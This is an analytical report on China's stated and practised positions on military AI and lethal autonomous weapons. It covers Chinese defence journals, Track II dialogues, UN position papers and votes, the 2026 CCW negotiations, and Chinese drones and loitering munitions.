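Bresnick's review is the most thorough study of Chinese journal writing on military AI. Bresnick searched a Chinese academic database for articles published from January 2020 to December 2022, picked out 130 relevant to military AI and read each in full. Of these, 59 discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology. People at PLA institutions wrote 20, staff of defence companies and research organisations wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 were by writers with other affiliations or none listed.

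These authors expected a great deal from AI, including faster decisions, more precise strikes and fewer people on the battlefield. But most thought the United States was ahead, and a team at a Tsinghua University laboratory described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy". Bresnick thinks this is an overstatement. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military keeps some data on paper and seldom digitises it. Others pointed out that China has not fought a war in over four decades, so its weapons have little combat data to learn from, and that data from exercises might prepare a system badly for real fighting.

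Some authors wrote that AI cannot make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants. Others considered autonomous weapons unreliable and hard to predict or explain, or feared that people might not be able to control AI fully. At least one explicitly urged caution in using AI for military purposes.

The review is good evidence that such doubts can be published in China and are fairly common among specialists. It can't show how common, because Bresnick concentrated on the 59 articles that raised obstacles and set aside the other 71. For the same reason, it doesn't prove that Chinese experts in general distrust military AI. Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. An author who merely wanted better sensors was therefore counted as thinking China's sensors inadequate, which overstates the doubts. Self-censorship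 and state censorship, which Bresnick acknowledges, have the opposite effect because they hide some doubts.

Most of these authors objected that AI did not work well enough yet. An officer who distrusts a target-recognition program because it makes mistakes may accept it once it makes fewer, and AI has improved a great deal since 2022. Only an objection in principle, such as the view that a machine can't bear responsibility for killing, would still apply to a more reliable system. The articles also contain an argument for more autonomy, though Bresnick doesn't develop it. Many authors feared that the PLA could not keep its communications working in a major war, and that parts of it would depend for some time on expensive, fragile data links. A loitering munition that needs an operator's approval can't attack when the link fails, so a planner who worried about both AI's reliability and communications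 might want better AI and less supervision.

CSET's later study *China's Military AI Wish List* provides a check on the journals by examining what the PLA has asked suppliers to build. The requests cover every domain of warfare and include software to help commanders with tactical decisions such as targeting. The doubts in the journals evidently didn't stop the military from buying. But a person still has to act on the advice of decision-support software, so the requests for it are weak evidence about weapons that attack by themselves.

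### Ambiguity as a strategy or a by-product

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find that China repeatedly supports a legal ban on autonomous weapons while promoting a definition so narrow that it excludes uses of AI China considers beneficial. They trace this to competition among groups in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy, which have different habits and aims. Each group develops its own idea of acceptable autonomy, and these differences pull the national position in several directions.

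Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, mapped the domestic debate through official, military and academic texts and identified three principles: rejecting universal ethics in favour of standards that each sovereign state sets, prioritising Party-led human control, and using ambiguity strategically to cooperate abroad without giving up security interests.

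China's official position may be vague because of rivalry between institutions or because the leadership wants it to be. If rivalry is the cause, diplomats, engineers and officers should use noticeably different definitions, and the official line should shift when one group gains influence. If the vagueness is deliberate, the same vague phrases should appear everywhere and survive changes of personnel. The repetition that Lim found in PLA Daily fits deliberate vagueness better, although one newspaper can't show much about rivalry between institutions. Lim's count also fits poorly with the principle of Party-led control, because PLA Daily's writers mostly defended the commander's role on operational grounds. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson read a wider range of texts, including official ones, in which the Party's leadership is more prominent.

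### General Zhu's article

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese defence journal. One was by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, an elite college for communications technology and the command of ground forces. Zhu argued that AI should automate decisions in real time. According to Sizov, Zhu also wrote that the PLA must collect huge amounts of battlefield data, display the situation as it develops and use algorithms to produce the best plans.

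Scholars at the same university and the National University of Defense Technology wrote the other article. According to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, they proposed that people and machines work more closely together on decisions, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans. This is close to the PLA Daily formula in which AI assists and the commander decides. The two articles appeared in the same issue or close to it, and the difference between them suggests that PLA authors have no single approved phrase for how much of a decision a machine may take.

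Zhu sounds much bolder than the authors in Bresnick's review and outranks most of them. Part of the difference in tone may be due to timing, since Bresnick's sample ends in December 2022. The difference is also smaller than it looks, because Zhu demands more data. That would count as an obstacle under Bresnick's rule that recommendations reveal weaknesses, and data was one of the main problems the earlier authors raised.

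There are two further reasons not to take the article as evidence that the PLA will let machines decide on attacks. First, Zhu wrote that China could gain relatively large strategic advantages from fairly small investments. This reads like a request for funding, some of which would probably go to Zhu's university. Second, the phrase about automating decisions comes from a Ukrainian account of an English report on a Chinese text. A translator could easily mistranslate software that assists with decisions as software that makes them, and even an exact translation would not show whether Zhu meant choosing a route for a convoy or approving a strike.

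### The Fudan scholar and the September essays

Unofficial dialogues, known as Track II, let scholars and former officials discuss ideas without committing their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In September 2026 Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of essays by an American participant, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese participant, Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai.

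Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang proposed red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks. Jiang also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

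| Jiang's proposal | Official Chinese wording | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI must not decide to use nuclear weapons | Xi and Biden, November 2024: humans should control the decision | Close |
| AI must not attack nuclear command systems by itself | China's disarmament ambassador, June 2026: military AI could affect strategic stability | Names a specific limit where the ambassador named a risk |
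| The two countries should define "meaningful human control" | Defence ministry, March 2026: all relevant weapon systems must be under human control | Asks for what the wording leaves out |

Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) gives the defence ministry's position. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes the foreign ministry using almost the same words at a summit on military AI, including "relevant", though officials don't say which systems are relevant.

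Jiang wants a definition because the two governments could otherwise use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. The same problem arises with the brigade whose munition finishes its attack after the link fails. Of these proposals, only the definition would clearly affect such a munition, since the others concern nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. The dialogue's members found the vocabulary difficult, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* describes how the two teams decided to build parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, so that each side could see precisely what the other meant.

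In May, Jiang (2026) had set out a longer list of proposals in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a brief for a Seoul-based network of political and military figures. Jiang proposed that both countries promise not to attack AI in each other's nuclear command systems, and that they gradually ban unmanned platforms from carrying nuclear weapons, starting with the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. The ban is the boldest idea, because other reviews suggest that China is interested in nuclear-armed unmanned systems. European Leadership Network (2023) and Yuan (2026) both list "autonomous nuclear weapons systems" among China's military AI interests, but their wording is so similar that it may be a single judgement.

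Jiang belongs to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and has taken part in several unofficial dialogues, so Chinese diplomats have probably heard these ideas. Jiang holds no military post, and writes in the brief that scholars still know little about how much armed forces use AI, which makes it hard to say what meaningful human control would require. Jiang can therefore help explain how Beijing talks about human control, but probably can't say what a Chinese brigade is permitted to do.

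Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by the following week. That week China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, who is far senior to Jiang, wrote in a government outlet that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had gone from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. Some of Jiang's ideas also face practical objections. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, doubts the value of the existing crisis hotline, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the balloon incident of February 2023 and lower-ranking officers can't act before the leadership has decided on a response.

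Remarks by a retired officer are even weaker evidence of the official position. Zhou Bo, a former PLA senior colonel, said at Tsinghua on 30 June 2026 that China and the United States should lead in making rules instead of waiting for Europe (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). This may reflect a preference in Beijing for dealing with Washington directly, but Zhou no longer speaks in an official capacity.

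### Whether the idea came first

Journals and dialogues help forecast policy only if ideas appear there before they appear in official texts. To test this, a researcher would choose a specific idea, find its first appearance in a journal or dialogue, and compare the date with that of the first official text that adopts it. It doesn't matter for forecasting whether the scholar persuaded the government or a ministry commissioned the article, so long as the article came first. The researcher must also count the ideas that nobody adopted. A handful of cases are easy to check:

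| Idea | Unofficial source or textbook | Policy | Did it come before policy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Peaceful rise" | Zheng, 2003 | Leaders' speeches from late 2003 | Yes, but leaders soon dropped it |
| Network warfare forces | Textbook, 2013 | New force to oversee them, 2015 | Yes, though the forces already existed |
| Intelligentised warfare | Textbook, 2020 | Xi's speech, 2017 | No |
| Shielding nuclear command from cyberattack | Chinese–American report, 2021 | None in bilateral agreements by May 2026 | Not adopted |
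| Human control of nuclear launch | Brookings–Tsinghua talks from 2019 | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes, by the organisers' account |
| Shared definition of human control | Jiang, September 2026 | None in the November 2026 agreement | Too early to judge |

The nuclear case is the most impressive, but the claim comes from an interested party. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says five years of discussion in its dialogue laid the groundwork for the 2024 agreement. That may be right, since the participants had the contacts and the time. But Brookings cites no memo, draft or official to confirm the link, and the two governments could have reached such a simple, cautious principle without help.

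In 2021 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment published a joint report on cyber threats to nuclear command, and participants in unofficial talks urged both governments to address the danger. Jiang writes that their points did not enter US–China policy. Some of the same concerns reappear in the 2026 proposals, so no government has yet adopted the idea. On the shared definition, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen agreement would work.

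Six memorable cases can't show how often Chinese scholarly proposals become policy, and there seems to be no published count. Probably few do, even if nearly every new policy had a scholarly forerunner. *Decoding Chinese concepts for the global order*, from the German China research institute MERICS, calls academic debates a "limited window" into how the Party leadership sees the world.

A better test is possible for autonomous weapons. Bresnick's 130 articles, some of which discuss the ethics and law of such weapons, run from January 2020 to December 2022. That period includes the months before and after China told other states which autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. A researcher could look for each feature of China's definition in the articles published before the announcement, and also list the features that scholars proposed and China left out. If the official features were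 no more common beforehand than the omitted ones, the journals would not have been useful for predicting China's definition.

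## Position papers, statements and votes at the United Nations

China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons became known through a 2022 paper, but Chinese diplomats had given the GGE almost the same list of five features in April 2018. At that time the list defined LAWS in general, and China later used it to define only the unacceptable ones. Anyone tracing the declared position therefore has to compare whole documents, because a phrase can stay the same while the proposal around it changes.

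### What China has proposed since 2016

In December 2016 China submitted a position paper to the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, one of the meetings held every five years to assess the treaty. In it, China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modeled on the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The 1995 protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. It does not ban making them, and it exempts lasers that blind someone as a side effect of legitimate military use. A similar treaty on LAWS would be short, cover one narrowly defined weapon, and leave research unrestricted.

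China's 2018 paper defined LAWS narrowly, as weapons that are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. On 13 April 2018, the last day of a GGE session, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to conclude a succinct protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would still have let states develop and produce them, which some foreign reports did not mention.

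In December 2021, China shifted its focus to military AI as a whole, from command software to weapons, in a position paper for the Sixth Review Conference. It asked states to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control and to make sure people could suspend them at any time.

China (2022) combined the two approaches in its July working paper on LAWS. It classed systems with the five features from 2018 as "unacceptable" and suggested that states work towards a legal instrument to prohibit them, again on the model of blinding lasers. It used the 2021 language to describe "acceptable" systems, which may be highly autonomous but must always stay under human control. China proposed no treaty for acceptable systems and left each country to choose measures that suit its national situation.

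In October 2025 a Chinese representative told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that China supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", according to the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The arms control white paper and a working paper from China (2025) for the annual meeting of the CCW's parties followed on 27 November. The meeting had ended two weeks earlier, and a footnote in the working paper explains that China submitted it late to include the most recent information. Neither the working paper nor the white paper's passage on military AI mentions the five features, a ban on autonomous weapons or a treaty about them.

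| Document | Main content | Compared with earlier documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper, December 2016 | Binding protocol on the use of LAWS | Starting point |
| Paper, April 2018 | Five features that define LAWS | Narrows the subject |
| Statement, April 2018 | Short protocol banning use of fully autonomous lethal weapons | Repeats the aim of 2016 |
| Paper, December 2021 | Principles for all military AI | Adds human control and suspension at any time |
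| Paper, July 2022 | Ban for systems with all five features, national rules for the rest | Joins the 2018 list to the 2021 principles |
| Speech, October 2025 | Binding instrument when conditions are mature | Keeps the treaty, with a condition |
| White paper, November 2025 | Human control of relevant weapons | Omits the ban, the features and the treaty |
| CCW paper, November 2025 | The GGE should continue its discussions | Omits all these and human control too |
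| Speech, October 2026 | Four principles for military AI | Repeats human control |

The table is weak evidence that China has retreated from a ban, because most of the white paper is about other weapons and much of the CCW paper is about clearing landmines. An omission tells an analyst more when the same document treats a neighbouring subject differently, as the white paper does. In its chapter on emerging fields, China's State Council Information Office calls a binding treaty "the fundamental solution" to an arms race in outer space, where China and Russia proposed a draft treaty in 2008. On cyberspace, it encourages new legal instruments "when condition permits". On military AI, it asks for a governance framework based on broad consensus and does not mention a treaty. Beijing evidently did not want to advertise a treaty on autonomous weapons to a general audience that month. This does not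 amount to a withdrawal, because China had repeated its conditional support to the First Committee only weeks before.

The white paper also says that weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", a reason that shorter quotations omit. Its section on nuclear forces reflects the same concern, describing the safeguards that stop anyone from launching a missile without orders from the Central Military Commission. Human control in this sense is about obedience to orders, so a loitering munition that finishes its attack after jamming cuts the radio link has done nothing unauthorised if its brigade's orders allow it.

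Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, gave the most recent full statement to the First Committee on 8 October 2026. According to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), Sun named four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. "Differentiated regulation" is probably short for the "tiered and categorized regulation" in the 2022 paper, which would mean that China still distinguishes between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. Sun also said that countries should not use AI to seek "absolute military superiority".

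Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026), an English report of the same speech, covers nuclear weapons and missile defence but leaves out AI. Both outlets rank high, but their editors chose what to report, so neither report can replace the text of the speech. Sun may have mentioned a treaty even though China Daily's summary does not include one.

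### Five features and two ways of counting them

The 2022 paper is the closest China has come to telling other states which autonomous weapons it would prohibit, so its exact wording matters. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the five features are cumulative. On this reading, China would prohibit only weapons that have all five, which leaves out a wide range of systems, many of them under development in China.

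But China introduces the list with the words "include but not limited to", which could widen or narrow the ban. They widen it only if a weapon needs just some of the features to qualify. In that case, a weapon might be unacceptable for a reason that isn't on the list, and Mako's reading may be too strict. If a weapon must have every feature, adding a sixth makes the prohibited class smaller.

In its sentence about a treaty, China wrote that systems "with all of the five characteristics" clearly pose serious humanitarian risks, and that states could work towards prohibiting "such" systems. Mako is therefore right about the only binding rule that China proposed. The text leaves some doubt about whether Mako is also right about the label "unacceptable", which might carry some weaker consequence.

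The supervised loitering munition shows why this matters. It picks its own target within limits its crew has set, and an operator can recall it while the radio link holds.

| Feature in the 2022 paper | While the operator can recall it | After jamming cuts the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethal payload | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the entire task | No | Arguable |
| No way to terminate it once started | No | Yes, if it is built to carry on |
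| Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No | No |
| Learns and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No |

On the cumulative reading, a weapon is prohibited only if it has all five features, and the recallable munition has one, lethality. The alternative reading must be that a lethal weapon with any one of the other four is unacceptable, because if any single feature were enough, lethality alone would make a rifle unacceptable. The recallable munition has none of those four, so it isn't prohibited on this reading either.

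Once the link fails, nobody can stop the munition, so it becomes unacceptable on the looser reading. On the cumulative reading, it still lacks at least two of the required features. The entry marked "arguable" depends on when the task begins. If it begins when the crew chooses the area and target, people controlled part of it. If it begins when the munition starts to search, they may have controlled none of it. China acknowledged that this feature needs work when it encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

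China's paper divides autonomous weapons into two categories, acceptable and unacceptable, but its definitions also leave some weapons in neither. China wrote that people can suspend an acceptable system "at any time" and that such a system complies with the basic principles of humanitarian law. People cannot suspend a munition at any time if it keeps operating when jammed, so it is not acceptable. But it lacks the five features of an unacceptable system, so China would not prohibit it either.

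The strictness of China's policy depends on how it treats weapons that fit neither its "acceptable" nor its "unacceptable" category. If they count as unacceptable, China has proposed a broader prohibition than most supporters of a treaty would, since few missiles can be called back after launch. Beijing is very unlikely to have meant that. If they count as acceptable, the condition that people can stop a weapon at any time restricts little. The second interpretation is much more plausible, because China warned in the same paper that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence. It also divided an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and argued that autonomy in some of these steps need not make a weapon indiscriminate.

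China also said openly that armies want autonomy because it lets weapons depend less on "human and external resources" and survive better in a complex battle. This description fits a munition that doesn't need its radio link.

One objection to the proposal is that it would ban something already illegal. A weapon that kills regardless of its target can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, as humanitarian law requires, and no sensible commander would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that changes unpredictably. The defence is that the blinding laser protocol also banned a weapon before armies relied on it, and that such a treaty might be widened later. This is reasonable, but a treaty limited to systems with all five features would not affect any weapon described so far in China's military press, including the drone network that Zhang and Meng want to keep working after losing a command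 post.

### Waiting until conditions are ripe

By 2024 China backed a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", according to a statement from that year quoted by Mako. The October 2025 speech uses "mature" instead of "ripe", which is probably a different translation of the same phrase.

China has not said which conditions it means, who would decide that they exist, or by when. Mako takes the phrase to mean that states must first reach consensus on what LAWS are and on the scope of the rules. The 2022 paper supports this reading, because in it China called the definition the key to negotiating any practical control measures and warned that a broader discussion would make an outcome harder to reach. This is still an interpretation, and China could add another condition without contradicting anything on record.

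The CCW decides by consensus, so if conditions are ripe only when all the parties agree, one objector can keep them unripe. As long as Russia refuses to negotiate, China can support a treaty in principle without showing what it would accept. China could also be the objector itself, and its own reluctance would then count as evidence that the time had not come.

The phrase can also be read more charitably. Governments often want to know what they are negotiating about before they start, and a treaty that the main producers of autonomous weapons refused to join would restrain few of those weapons. The white paper uses similar wording for cyberspace, "when condition permits", so an analyst shouldn't read this stock phrase as a loophole carefully designed for autonomous weapons, though it works as one whatever the intention.

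By September 2026 the GGE had made some progress towards the condition as Mako understands it. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, describes a text defining LAWS that 128 countries had agreed on. If China had been waiting for a shared definition, it now had less reason to wait. The General Assembly's vote the following month could show whether its position had changed.

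### The votes in New York

All UN members sit on the First Committee, which votes each autumn on draft resolutions. The full General Assembly, or plenary, usually votes on the same texts in December. The resolutions are not binding. The figures below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | Main request | Committee | Plenary | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | The Secretary-General should collect states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Abstained |
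| 2024 | Talks open to all states in New York in 2025 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Not among the opponents |
| 2025 | The CCW should complete its draft elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Abstained |
| 2026 | The CCW should "advance to negotiations" | 163–5–9 | Due in December | Not among the opponents |

Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* gives the First Committee's vote totals for 2024, and Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024) compares that year's plenary vote with the previous year's. The totals do not show whether China abstained or voted in favour in 2024. The 2025 plenary vote is the best documented, because the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the seven abstainers: Argentina, China,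 Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

The totals change from one vote to the next mostly because attendance changes. Podar lists five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, whose votes in favour in the 2024 plenary raised the total from 161 to 166. In all seven votes, between 90 and 93 per cent of the states that voted were in favour. The roll calls show that the majority has stayed about the same size while the resolutions have become more demanding, although Mako sees a broadening coalition in the 2025 result.

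Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the five states that voted against on 29 October 2026, but does not name the nine that abstained. China may therefore have abstained, voted in favour or missed the vote. Abstention is by far the most likely, though this is an inference. China had abstained on a milder request a year earlier, and Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, would probably have reported a switch by a permanent member of the Security Council. The UN secretariat's annual list of results, which gives each state's vote by name, would show how China voted. The previous edition is the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

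Roll-call votes are a better guide to China's position than the UN library's catalogue. China abstained on the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), but the library record lists China and Russia among the resolution's additional sponsors. Russia voted against it, and governments don't normally sponsor a text and then oppose it. The note also cites the record of a different meeting from the one at which the Assembly voted, so the sponsors listed probably belong to another resolution. An analyst who relied on the note would have wrongly reported that China was sponsoring a step towards a treaty.

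China's reasons are harder to establish than its votes. Russia gave its reasons in 2023, when its delegate said the draft sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). China also prefers that forum. Its speech of October 2025 comes closest to explaining its vote the following month, and contains two possible reasons, the forum and the timing.

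The choice of forum is a good explanation for China's reluctance in 2024, when the resolution set up talks in New York, but a weaker one for 2025. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's own members to finish the GGE's work (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). That was close to what China itself was asking for, although the resolution also encouraged wider exchanges among states. The remaining possible objection is to the final phrase, "with a view to future negotiations". If China abstained because of that phrase, then in December 2025 it did not think conditions were ripe for negotiations and did not want a resolution to suggest that they soon would be.

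China is willing to vote against disarmament resolutions, not just abstain. In the same plenary, it was one of five states to vote against a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors UN disarmament meetings, also lists China among the states that had requested votes on that text. China does not oppose every resolution on military AI, however. It was not listed as opposing or abstaining when 167 states supported further informal talks on AI in the military domain, so it either voted in favour or took no part. Another resolution called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. China was not among the nine states that voted against it, but it may have been one of the 44 that abstained, which the UN's summary does not name.

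The resolutions a government sponsors are also evidence of its priorities. China regularly sponsors a First Committee resolution that promotes international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology and is aimed at export controls. The state broadcaster CGTN reported on 4 December 2026 that the plenary had again adopted it by an overwhelming margin. In the 2022 paper, China likewise warns that broad prohibitions on autonomous weapons might limit countries' rights to use the underlying technologies peacefully.

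### Geneva in September and November 2026

In 2023 the parties gave the GGE a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". By the end of 2025 many governments thought the GGE had done enough to start negotiating, and 44 of them told the parties' annual meeting in a joint paper that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. In its late paper of 27 November to the same meeting, China welcomed the GGE "continuing its discussions" within its mandate and hoped for substantive progress as soon as possible.

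Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reports in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that 76 states had backed negotiations on the basis of the draft by 4 September 2026, and that 70 of them were parties to the CCW. The group also counts how often delegations speak. It recorded 49 countries speaking in the March session and named the 26 that spoke at least five times. Russia spoke most often, and the United States was fourth. China isn't on the list, so it spoke four times at most. By the last morning of the September session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more.

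These numbers are a rough measure, because one well-placed sentence can matter more than ten speeches and delegations also bargain in private. Still, China left most of the public argument to others, even though it has one of the largest armed forces in the world and its own definition to defend.

Foreign accounts agree on who obstructed the talks. In the AFP report on September's agreement, Lex International, the campaign group Løvold works for, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. The report doesn't mention China.

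The Review Conference that opened on 16 November had to decide what would replace the GGE's expiring mandate. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the issue, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked the delegates in a video message to aim for an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries supported negotiating binding rules (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026).

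Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, the mark of disputed wording, around all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal. One alternative was to "consider and formulate", which is what the GGE had already been doing since 2023. Another was that the new instrument should mainly clarify or codify existing law. Løvold follows the text through Friday night as the majority gave ground:

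| Stage | What states would produce |
| --- | --- |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that specifies and codifies existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol |
| Later | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol |
| Later still | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | States would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
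| 3.30 a.m. | States would "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The Brussels Times describes the outcome more hopefully than Løvold does, citing the conference's president, Julien Thöni, who said 128 states would start drafting an instrument over the next two years. Both accounts are accurate, because states will draft an instrument but have not agreed whether it will be binding.

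The public record does not show what China did that night, but the last version closely fits the position in China's 2025 papers. It keeps the subject in the CCW, continues the discussion and makes no commitment to a ban. It is also compatible with the October 2025 speech, because states can still decide later to make the instrument binding. A Chinese delegate could have supported almost every line in the table without departing from instructions.

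### Abstaining, staying quiet and supporting

In 2025 and 2026, a government could easily show support for negotiations by voting for a non-binding resolution or signing a joint statement. China had an extra incentive to vote in favour in 2025, because the United States had just joined the states voting against. A vote in favour would have put China on the side of 164 states and the United States among six opponents. China abstained, even though the text favoured its preferred forum. This is fairly strong evidence that China was not ready to negotiate on the terms then available.

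Abstention is hard to tell apart from discreet opposition. A government that wants a narrow treaty but thinks the GGE's draft too broad would abstain, because a vote in favour might commit it to more than it wants. A government that wants no treaty, but has told the UN since 2016 that it supports one, would also abstain, because a vote against would expose its opposition.

China's silence during the Review Conference is even weaker evidence of its position than an abstention, because Russia's objection made a Chinese one unnecessary. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a government ready to negotiate abstains on such a resolution 10% of the time, and a government that isn't ready abstains 60% of the time. An abstention then multiplies the odds that the government isn't ready by six. But if both kinds of government would stay quiet 95% of the time while Russia objects,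 silence doesn't change the odds. Further abstentions add less evidence than the first, because diplomats tend to repeat last year's vote unless somebody changes their instructions.

Three developments could show whether China is a reluctant supporter of a treaty or a quiet opponent. The most revealing would be if Russia and the United States dropped their objections, because China would then have to accept a negotiating mandate or openly block it. That looks unlikely soon. The drafting sessions of the next two years are more likely to help. If China proposes its own treaty language, other delegations can see whether it still insists on all five features or would settle for fewer. China could also replace "when conditions are ripe" with a condition that others can check, such as agreement on a particular definition.

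A treaty process outside the CCW, which Løvold thinks is now the only way forward, would be a poor test of China's position. China has said for years that the CCW is the right place for these talks, so it could stay away on procedural grounds, and its absence would not show whether it objected to the treaty or only to the venue.

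## Weapons, summit agreements and declarations China did or did not sign

What a government builds, sells and signs can confirm or contradict its statements. If China said that people control its weapons and then fielded one that nobody could call back, the weapon would be better evidence than the statement, but such clear cases are rare.

### Advertised, tested and fielded autonomy

Advertised autonomy is only a maker's claim. Tested autonomy has worked at least once, usually in conditions the maker or the military chose. If the autonomy has been fielded, a unit has the weapon, though its orders may forbid soldiers to use the most autonomous setting.

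The oldest and best evidence that China has fielded an autonomous weapon is its purchase in the 1990s of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar signals. No operator chooses which radar it attacks, so the Harpy is an out-of-the-loop munition. In 2017 a Chinese company marketed a very similar weapon, the ASN-301, and that summer the PLA drove anti-radar drones past Xi in a parade.

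A munition of this kind counts as a LAWS under the GGE's working description, but it falls well outside the class that China would prohibit because it doesn't learn and attacks only radars. There is no public information on whether Chinese crews can recall theirs after launch. If they can't, the white paper's assurance that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" is true only if choosing the area and type of target counts as control, or if officials don't consider the munition "relevant".

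Evidence about swarms is newer but comes from tests. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed one soldier supervising more than 200 drones, which could coordinate with each other under jamming. If every drone found a target and the soldier needed ten seconds to approve each attack, the last drone would wait more than half an hour. An army attacking with such a swarm would almost have to let the operator approve targets in groups, or merely watch. But some of the 200 may only scout, jam or act as decoys, and CCTV did not show anyone approving a strike. CCTV also had a foreign audience to impress, above all in Taiwan.

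University research is further from battlefield use. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that engineers at Beihang University in Beijing had modelled defending drones on hawks, which pick out the most vulnerable prey, and attacking drones on doves. In a simulation of five against five, the hawks destroyed all the doves in about five seconds. Nobody could approve five separate attacks in that time, so defence against drones is one of the areas where the PLA is most likely to drop human approval of each attack. It is also one of the least controversial, because the targets carry no people.

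The PLA's procurement notices show what it wants to buy. In October 2025 Reuters described about two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. In a November 2024 tender, the PLA sought robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. This fits CSET's finding that the military is asking suppliers for AI in every domain of war. But a drone that tracks a target may still need permission to attack it, and a tender is for something the buyer doesn't yet have. The PLA also has no reason to publish its most sensitive requests, so a lack of tenders for weapons that attack without approval would be weak evidence that it doesn't want them.

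Exports are the weakest evidence of PLA practice. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out lethal strikes. Ziyan marketed its Blowfish armed helicopter drones as able to perform precision strikes autonomously. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, and "autonomous" in a brochure may mean only that the aircraft flies its own route. Even if the claim is accurate, the customer decides how to use the drone. Beijing is responsible only for allowing the sale, but that still bears on its position, because the blinding laser protocol that China wants to copy bans transfers as well as use.

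| System | Latest public stage | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Fielded | Whether crews can recall it |
| Swarm of more than 200 drones | Tested | Who approves attacks, if it makes any |
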